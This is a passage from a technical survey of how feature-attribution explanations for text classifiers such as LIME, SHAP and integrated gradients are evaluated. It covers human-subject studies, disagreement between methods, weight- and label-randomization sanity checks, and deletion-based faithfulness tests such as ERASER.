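Before seeing the explanations, students answered correctly about 63 per cent of the time on film reviews and 71 per cent on income records. Only LIME on income records produced a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.014), which is fairly weak evidence in a table of ten comparisons. LIME may still help with text, because the 95 per cent interval for the text results runs from roughly 9 points worse to 11 points better.

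A local explanation of one text may reveal little about another. For example, a model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had given all three replaced words weights below 0.04, so a student would not have expected the change to matter. LIME also had no score for "devoid" or the other new words, because even a perfect attribution covers only the words in the original sentence.

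Hase and Bansal also had students rate the explanations. On text, students gave LIME the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, but the study found no sign that higher-rated explanations made students more likely to predict the model's output correctly. People can evidently find an explanation informative without learning much about what the model will do.

### Making decisions with a model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and a model make better decisions together than either does alone. They noticed that many earlier studies used models much more accurate than the participants. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. Explanations can easily seem useful in such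 a case, even though letting the model decide alone would give the most accurate results.

Bansal and colleagues selected examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, with around 100 per condition after screening. In two of the tasks, workers judged the sentiment of 50 reviews, of beer in one task and books in the other. The model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), was right on 84 per cent of the selected reviews. Some workers saw its recommendation and confidence, and others also saw words that LIME had highlighted.

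| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| Person with recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| Person with recommendation, confidence and LIME highlights | 88% |

The model's help was useful, and the highlights added nothing measurable. The result on book reviews was similar. One of the researchers also chose highlights by hand, as an upper limit on quality, but these did not produce significantly better decisions than LIME's. (The third task used law-school admission questions and written explanations, so it doesn't test attribution.)

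Highlights made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, the opposite of the appropriate trust DARPA wanted. On beer reviews, highlighting the words for the predicted class raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, the highlights improved decisions by about 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model's errors on book reviews were obvious enough to make people wary.

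It is hard to show that explanations help people judge sentiment, because anyone can read a review and find the important words without help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimated how much the explanations could in principle have added to participants' other information, and found little for sentiment. It found more for deception detection, where LIME heat maps reliably improved people's decisions, but so did heat maps that highlighted words at random. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so they may have helped by making people more willing to follow a model that was far more accurate than they were.

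### Learning to fool a fake-review detector

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a task that people can hardly do, classifying hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 89.8 per cent for BERT and 87.8 per cent for a logistic regression on single words.

The 173 participants guessed a model's output for each review and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model changed its answer. They saw the model's new output after each edit. They could not change what the reviewer said about the stay, but they could make edits such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We". Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Most groups saw highlighted words, but only in the training reviews. Success on the test reviews would show that participants had learned something about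 the model that they could apply to new reviews.

Two of the groups that worked with BERT received explanations from a second model. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on 13,700 further hotel reviews and trained a linear "student" model to imitate its answers. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of these reviews. One group saw highlights based on the student's weights. The other saw these highlights and a model-level explanation that listed the 20 words that counted most strongly for each class.

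| Explanation of BERT during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Predictions flipped in training | Predictions flipped in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were on the screen, but not in the test. Only the group given word lists flipped clearly more test predictions than the group given no explanations. People in the word-list group had learned which words BERT generally associated with fake reviews, and they used those words in about one in five edits.

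This is good evidence that model-level explanations can be more useful than local ones, but it comes from one task with about 25 people per group. A list of 20 words may also be easier to remember than the highlights in 20 reviews. Nobody tried the same experiment with lists made by pooling LIME or integrated-gradients scores, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the student model and how much from the format.

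No explanation made people significantly better at guessing BERT's output. Highlights didn't significantly help with logistic regression either, even though they showed the model's exact weights. Participants guessed its output correctly 54.5 per cent of the time with highlights and 53.1 per cent without. Unfaithful attributions therefore cannot be the whole reason. A prediction may depend on small contributions from dozens of words, which people can't easily add up in their heads.

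### Misread highlights

Readers can also misunderstand the colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences each. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the colours at random and tested only whether people read them correctly.

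Colour had by far the largest influence on ratings of a word's importance, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Ratings were lower in long sentences and rose gradually over the course of the experiment.

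Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores from the Language Interpretability Tool. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but some of the other effects were less consistent. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with SHAP scores on Wikipedia text. The effect disappeared when bar charts replaced the coloured boxes, so the display seems to cause it, not the scores.

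The influence of sentiment is harder to fix. Schuff and colleagues think people partly answered the easier question of which words they would have found important themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would matter. Someone who reasons like this could overlook a shortcut even when the heat map shows it correctly, since a shortcut is often a token that should not matter.

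### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Differences like those in the scores for "not good" also arise in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attributions. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mainly looked at the top 5 to 10 features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

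One interviewee described two explanations of the same model's prediction that a loan should be refused. A bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first explanation and against it in the second. The interviewee was prepared to trust the prediction given the first explanation, but not the second.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, disagreed when explaining an LSTM that sorted sentences from news articles into four topics. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, the two lists had the same word in fewer than a tenth of the 11 places. This measure is strict, because two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61 per cent of their top words regardless of order. The methods still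 disagreed more on text than on tables of personal data, perhaps because a sentence has more features to rank.

A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found substantial differences in the top-ranked features between repeated runs of SHAP on tabular data, even when the scores looked numerically stable.

Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of attributions for a model that predicted criminal reoffending from seven features. When participants saw a disagreement between KernelSHAP and another method, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time. They chose gradient times input 7 per cent of the time when it was an option. The most common reasons they gave were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33 per cent), that one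 explanation matched their intuition better (32 per cent), and that LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data (23 per cent).

As with "not good", such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any method is wrong. The right choice depends on what a person wants to find out, but none of the three common reasons had to do with that.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The first two groups, 12 people in all, make up the paper's "86 per cent" without a principled solution.

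## Whether attributions depend on what the model learned: randomization tests from 2018

An attribution should describe a particular trained model, so it should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this expectation into a test. It requires neither a known correct attribution nor human judges, so it avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by appearance.

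At the time, researchers often chose between saliency methods by how convincing their pictures looked. Adebayo and colleagues compared such pictures with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output closely resembled the pictures from some saliency methods. A person who saw a bird's outline highlighted could easily conclude that the classifier had recognised the bird.

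### Random weights and random labels

The experiments in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" all used images, drawn from ImageNet (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues computed an attribution, replaced the weights of the network's output layer with random values, and computed the attribution again. They randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until they had replaced all the learned weights. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

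For its label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained a new network on shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. The network could do this only by memorising the examples, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If this network's attributions match those of a network trained on the true labels, the attributions cannot explain anything the second network learned from those labels.

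"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared attributions using several measures, including Spearman's rank correlation, computed on both the signed scores and their absolute values. This correlation is 1 when two attributions rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | – | Passed |
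| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Multiply gradients by the input | Signed ranking changed, but the picture still looked like the input |

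In the weight test, the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random. They did change in the label test, but the scores were still positive over most of the digit, so any one map would have looked plausible on its own.

### Why some methods miss the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same fault in several other methods that alter the backward pass, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Many of these methods pass back only positive contributions, and a small invented network shows why that is a problem.

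Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit sends 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second unit sends 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. After four layers, the first input has 57.5 per cent of the relevance if it all started at the first output, and 56.7 per cent if it all started at the second. The two outputs stand for different classes, but their attributions are almost the same, and each further layer brings them closer.

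Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of non-negative matrices generally converge in this way. In one of their image networks, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The proof does not exactly cover Guided Backpropagation, but that method is also insensitive to the later layers, which decide the class.

Negative contributions prevent this convergence, and the proportional rule that Arras and colleagues used for text passes them on. In simple ReLU networks, the rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Sixt and colleagues say that integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP also avoid the convergence, because integrated gradients uses true gradients and the other two use only the model's outputs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports an extreme case of this dependence on outputs, in which a fully randomized image network no longer responded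 to the picture and its LIME and KernelSHAP maps became completely uniform.

### The input multiplier

Integrated gradients has a different problem. One factor in each score, the input's distance from the baseline, x − x′, does not depend on the model's weights. For a linear model with weights w, the score is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × w_i

(Adebayo and colleagues print half this amount because of a stray α inside the integral. This contradicts completeness, because the scores would add up to only half the required total. The slip doesn't affect their experiments, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.)

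The six-feature sentiment classifier shows what the multiplier does. As a crude form of randomization, one can give the classifier the same six weights in reverse order:

| Feature | Value in the review | Original score | Score with reversed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of positive words | 3 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −10.0 | 4.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
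| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 1.5 | −3.6 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 2.93 | 10.48 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.09 with signs and 0.71 without them. The higher figure comes from the review's feature values, since the absolute weights before and after the reversal correlate at only 0.03. The missing exclamation mark scores zero whatever its weight, and a feature with a value of 4.19 will usually have a large score. Both columns are exact attributions for their models, so even a faithful method can look insensitive to weights when signs are ignored.

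Researchers were already debating whether attributions depend on a network's learned parameters before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks gave similar attributions, both visually and by numerical measures. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients replied in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) that this result came from the analysis, which ignored the signs of attributions and counted pixels that must score zero because they equal the black baseline. Such pixels make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image.

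Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers with zeros in the same half of their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' attributions fell to about 0.4. It could hardly fall further, because multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the attributions' signs, the correlation fell to zero. They claimed only that this experiment did not show attributions to be untrustworthy, not that they had shown attributions to be trustworthy.

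"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports the correlation with and without the signs of the scores. It concludes, more carefully, that people cannot reliably tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the maps. That conclusion seems right, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the display of attributions needed more work. The scores contain information about the weights, but a heat map that shows only the scores' absolute values discards much of it.

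### Randomizing BERT layer by layer

The image results might not apply to text, because text has no outline for the eye to recognise and a text attribution usually adds up hundreds of numbers per token. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI tested this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). They trained BERT on SST-2 and randomized it from the output layer downwards, computing integrated gradients at each step with and without the input multiplier.

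They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attributions have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The median similarity was close to zero for both versions, and the heat maps looked arbitrary as soon as the output layer was randomized. On images, though, the version with the multiplier stayed about twice as similar to the original as the version without it.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to summing scores over each token's embedding. With random weights, positive and negative terms in the sum largely cancel, and the total is about as likely to be negative as positive. The multiplier still affects how large a token's score can get, but not its sign.

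In the label test on text, the heat maps for the model trained on shuffled labels looked quite different from the originals. The evidence is thin, because the main text results come from a single sentence with ten random draws per layer, though a check on ten sentences showed similar patterns. *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* (2022) provides even less evidence, from only two pairs of product descriptions. Its method matched words such as "denim" and "jeans" when the model had trained weights, but picked out connecting words and full stops when the weights were random.

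### Random heads and retrained twins

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion in a larger study at Amazon. They tested 16 cases, pairing each of four datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB, with each of four pretrained networks, BERT and three related models. In each case they compared a trained classifier with another trained in the same way from different random starting values, and with a copy of the first classifier whose head had random weights. The head is the small set of layers on top that turns the pretrained network's output into a class.

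They took the top 25 per cent of tokens in each attribution and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. On this scale, 100 means identical lists, and two random lists would score about 14. The averages over the 16 cases were:

| Method | Trained model and twin | Trained model and random head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) | 67 | 64 |
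| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Plain-gradient attributions from the trained classifier overlapped as much with those from a classifier with a random head as with those from a retrained version, although most of the random-head classifiers were far less accurate. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the random-head classifiers from the retrained ones. Its average overlap of 29 for random heads includes one outlier, RoBERTa on IMDB, where the overlap was 85 and the random head seems to have put every review in the same class. Without that case, the average is 25.

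These results seem to contradict those of Kokhlikyan and colleagues, but the experiments differed in two ways. Kokhlikyan and colleagues eventually randomized every layer, while Zafar and colleagues randomized only the head. Zafar and colleagues had also trained at most the last two layers of the pretrained network, so all three of their classifiers shared most of their weights. The random-head model had therefore lost what it had learned about the task but kept nearly everything it had learned about language.

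The studies also differed in how they reduced each token's gradient to one score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed signed values. Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which has no sign, for all the gradient methods because it had outperformed gradient times input in their deletion test. The norm can hide even a complete reversal of the model's predictions. If the trained head were replaced with one that outputs the negative of every logit, the classifier would call every good review bad, but the norm of each token's gradient would not change.

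A random head has a similar, weaker effect. The gradient for token i is J_iᵀv, where v is the gradient at the pretrained network's output and J_i describes how strongly that output responds to the token. Randomizing the head changes v but not J_i. If v points in a random direction, the average of ‖J_iᵀv‖² is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J_i. So the tokens that the pretrained network responds to most will usually have high scores under any head.

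The missing signs are probably the more important difference. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also randomized only the output layer in the first step of their experiment, and the similarity of the signed scores was already near zero. KernelSHAP's scores are signed too, so its advantage over the gradient methods in the table may be partly due to the L2 norm rather than the gradients. Nobody seems to have compared signed and unsigned gradients on the same randomized heads.

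Zafar and colleagues also deleted tokens, highest-scored first, until the random-head model changed its answer. With BERT on SST-2, this took 26 per cent of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order and 49 per cent in random order. They count this gap as a failure, since the model had learned nothing about the task. But a model with a random head still computes its answer from the words, and a faithful attribution should find the words that affect that answer. The result does show that success in a deletion test is not evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

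### Why twins can differ

The axiom of implementation invariance applies only to networks that give exactly the same output for every input. The two trained models do not meet that condition. They gave the same label on between 88 and 98 per cent of the texts, and two models can agree on a label while giving it different probabilities. Zafar and colleagues nonetheless called the models almost functionally equivalent and took the differences between their attributions as a violation of the axiom.

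Suppose one model gives "dull" a weight of −3 and "tedious" a weight of −1, and a second model has these weights swapped. The models agree on every review that contains both words, but a correct attribution must rank "dull" higher for the first model and "tedious" higher for the second. Zafar and colleagues themselves mention this kind of redundancy as a possible cause.

The instability can still be a problem for users. In one of their examples, both models gave a positive label to a sentence that begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn", but only "at" and "yarn" were among the top six tokens in both models' attributions. A company that retrained its classifier could give a customer the same decision with a different explanation, and both explanations could be faithful. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that explanations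 of a French model for classifying journalistic texts also varied with the randomness of training.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) proposes rationale consistency as a fairer test for such cases. It compares models trained from different random seeds, along with models whose weights are random. Attributions should be similar when two models process a text similarly and different when they do not. The test doesn't assume that models trained from different seeds must have similar attributions, but it requires a way to measure how similarly they process the text.

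### A method that hides predictable words

Input marginalization, an attribution method designed for text, has a fault much like Guided Backpropagation's. It is a form of deletion that replaces a word instead of removing it, to avoid running the classifier on broken sentences. BERT predicts words for the gap, and the method averages the classifier's output over these words, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

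*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) points out that a word gets a score near zero when BERT can guess it from the rest of the sentence. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The classifier's average output over BERT's suggestions is therefore almost exactly its output for the original sentence, and "hot" scores near zero. This follows from the formula, regardless of the classifier. When Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's output layer three times, "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero every time. BERT guesses the exact missing word about half the time on film-review sentences, so the problem affects many words.

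On SST-2, randomizing the output layer changed the sign of a word's score 62 per cent of the time with input marginalization and 71 per cent with plain deletion. Pham and colleagues used only three classifiers per dataset, so this difference is weaker evidence than the argument based on the formula.

### Criticisms of the test

The test assumes that a trained and a random network should have different attributions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can undermine this assumption. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. If their saliency maps are similar, the saliency method may not be at fault.

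They designed tasks on which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one task, each image combined a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with a photograph from another group, such as a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, so it passed this test, as did the plain gradient.

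Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples. Their result does not refute Sixt and colleagues, because a method can respond to what the early layers have learned while missing most of what the last layers do. Yona and Greenfeld also accept that an explanation method should depend on the model it explains, but they worry that a well-designed version of the test may be too easy to pass to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

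Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did badly in it, but beat the gradient methods in a test that covers the highest-scoring parts of an image. The paper gives two reasons why the weight test might favour the wrong methods.

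A method that produced only noise would do very well on a randomization test, because two unrelated noisy maps have almost no similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers ignore some part of the input, no head above them can respond to it, so a faithful attribution must give that part a score near zero both before and after randomization. Strong signals tend to survive too. By one of their theorems, if every unit in one group is at least five times as active as every unit in another group of the same size, a random unit above them will receive more from the less active group only about 6 per cent of the time. Zafar and colleagues' experiment was close to this case, with a random head on top of layers that had kept their weights.

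Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. The attribution changed little, as it should have, because the model had changed little. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test should be used only to establish whether randomization has any effect on an attribution.

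In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with two new versions. The first averages each attribution over 50 slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. The second randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the scores become, instead of directly comparing the maps from before and after. On image models, the second version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. But it sometimes ranked a few real methods below randomly generated scores, so it was not fully convincing either.

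No method did best across all of Hedström and colleagues' datasets and networks. Every method's attributions, including Guided Backpropagation's, changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test. The 2018 list of passes and failures therefore depended a good deal on the tasks, the similarity measure and the treatment of signs.

### What a pass or a failure means

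Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all depend on a model's parameters, because they compute their scores from its derivatives or outputs. Guided Backpropagation nearly ignores the parameters on ordinary image tasks, and methods that pass back only positive relevance largely ignore those of the later layers. Even when a method does depend on the parameters, a heat map that omits the signs of the scores can look much the same after randomization. This happened with integrated gradients on images and with gradient norms on text when only the head was randomized.

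A method can pass these tests without being faithful. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the model's weights and present its output as word scores. The scores would change completely whenever any weight changed, but they would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient.

The tests also compare a working model with a broken one, which developers rarely need to do. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the names of prolific posters needs an attribution method that can distinguish it from a classifier that doesn't. Both would be trained, and both might be accurate. A method's attributions could change completely when the weights are randomized and still fail to distinguish these two classifiers.

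Random models are still a useful control, and not only for explanations of single predictions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. In many settings, the standard automatic scores for feature interpretability were about as high for randomly initialized models as for trained ones.

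## Tests that delete words, 2018–2026

If an attribution correctly identifies the words a model relied on, removing those words should change the output more than removing others. This deletion test works on ordinary trained models, so it comes closer than randomization to what a developer wants to know. Arras and colleagues used a deletion test in 2016 to compare relevance propagation with squared gradients. For some years, though, researchers used different measures on different datasets, which made their results hard to compare.

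### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. They also proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class on text x, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

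sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should keep the model nearly as confident as before.

The invented sentiment model gives "not good" a 0.82 probability of being negative. If an explanation highlights "not", deleting that word leaves "good", which has a probability of 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.62, so sufficiency is 0.20. If the explanation highlights "good" instead, comprehensiveness falls to 0.20 and sufficiency rises to 0.70, and both changes are for the worse.

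In longer texts, an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model is certain that a review is negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and certain that it is positive otherwise. For a review with both words, picking only "awful" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, because the model still predicts negative from "dreadful". Picking both words raises comprehensiveness to 1.

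To test a full set of scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens and average the results, so only the ranking of the tokens matters. On "not good", gradient times input, LIME, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all rank "not" first as evidence for the negative class, so they get the same result. The methods disagree about whether "good" counted for or against the film, but this test can't show which are right.

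The *ERASER* results for film reviews, using a BERT model with an LSTM on top, were:

| Source of scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both faithfulness measures here and on the four other datasets with a BERT-based model. On film reviews, however, its scores matched the words that people had marked only slightly better than random scores did, so it ranked last of the three methods on plausibility.

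### Conflicting rankings

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues compared LIME, single-word deletion, sampled Shapley values and three gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation. They reduced each token's gradient to one score in two ways, with the L2 norm and with the mean. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on three tasks: predicting the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of tweets, and whether one sentence follows from another.

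They used five criteria:

- how well the scores agree with words that people marked
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- how far performance falls as they mask 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the tokens, highest-scored first
- whether models that process a text similarly get similar attributions
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar attributions

A gradient method came first or second on the average of these criteria in all nine combinations of task and network. Scores depended heavily on how each word's values were reduced to a single number. For BERT on the sentence pairs, gradient times input averaged 0.796 with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the mean, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME averaged 0.809. Guided Backpropagation with the L2 norm also did well, although its output had barely depended on the model's weights in the 2018 image tests.

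The average includes agreement with people, which measures plausibility, so it does not rank the methods by faithfulness. But Atanasova and colleagues report that gradient methods also did best on the masking criterion alone. They did not test integrated gradients.

Zafar and colleagues reached a different ranking with a simpler measure. They replaced tokens with the model's "unknown word" token, highest-scored first, and counted how many they had to replace before the predicted label changed. The average percentages for BERT were:

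| Order of deletion | Financial headlines | SST-2 | IMDB | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 68 | 50 | 46 | 28 |
| Integrated gradients | 68 | 38 | 39 | 24 |
| KernelSHAP | 60 | 22 | 10 | 15 |
| Random | 72 | 61 | 58 | 51 |

KernelSHAP needed the fewest deletions in all 16 combinations of dataset and network. For BERT on the headlines, however, no method did much better than random order. Every method also did better than random order on the models with random heads, which had not learned the task.

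The experiments differ in too many ways to show why Atanasova and colleagues favoured gradients while the other two groups favoured LIME or KernelSHAP. They do agree that gradient methods work better with unsigned scores. In most of Zafar and colleagues' cases, these methods did much worse with a dot product, which gives signed scores, than with the L2 norm, which doesn't. This is a little surprising, because deleting a word that counts against the predicted class should make the model more confident, and only signed scores can rank such words last. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many components smooths out the differences between words.

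LIME and KernelSHAP may also have an advantage because they compute their scores from the model's outputs on texts with missing words, as the test does. Good test results do not require an attribution method, however. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, searched directly for the sets of words with the best scores, allowing each method about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Trying random sets and keeping the best beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A search that repeatedly made small changes to ten random starting sets did better still.

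### Deleting the least important words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which removes the lowest-scored word, recomputes the scores, and repeats as long as the model gives the same answer. The remaining words should be the ones that mattered to that answer. Feng and colleagues scored words by gradient times input, which in their experiments chose the same words as deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect.

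One of their models answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction shortened the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By the *ERASER* formula, the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 that the full question would score.

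This was not a rare case. With a search for the shortest possible remnant, the average length was 2.3 words for these questions, 2.3 for questions about photographs and 1.5 for the second sentence of a pair. Feng and colleagues left the paragraph, photograph or first sentence intact, so the models still had plenty to work with. But so did the people who tried the same tasks:

| Task | People's accuracy, original text | People's accuracy, reduced text |
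| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a paragraph | 81% | 32% |
| Sentence pairs: second follows from first | 76% | 28% |
| Sentence pairs: neither follows nor conflicts | 55% | 53% |
| Sentence pairs: second contradicts first | 76% | 61% |
| Questions about a photograph | 76% | 41% |

The figures for the paragraph questions include partial credit for overlapping answers. The models answered all of these examples correctly before and after reduction. People's accuracy hardly fell on the neutral pairs, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when there is little to go on. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one with words removed at random, people were split almost evenly.

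The words left after deletion could make no sense to people and still faithfully explain a strange model, and Feng and colleagues attribute such remnants mostly to flaws in the models. Neural networks tend to be overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. In one example, a paragraph says where each of two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question, and the model's confidence hardly changed. A heat map that left "Broncos" unshaded would have been correct and would have alerted a careful reader to a real fault in the model.

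Heat maps are less useful when the fault appears only after several deletions, because the scores for the full question don't show how importance will change as words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single low-scored word was deleted.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to give low-confidence predictions on reduced texts. Accuracy on full texts stayed about the same. The average number of words left after deletion rose from 2.3 to 5.0 for the paragraph questions, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for the sentence pairs.

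### Texts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that the model's output may change because the input is damaged, not because evidence is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this objection about altered images, and Sara Hooker and colleagues made the same argument in 2019, also about images. It applies to text too, since a review with half its words masked is as unfamiliar an input as an altered image.

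Hase and colleagues thought the argument was incomplete. When a particular trained model's confidence falls after words are replaced, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall, even though a different model trained on damaged texts might have responded differently.

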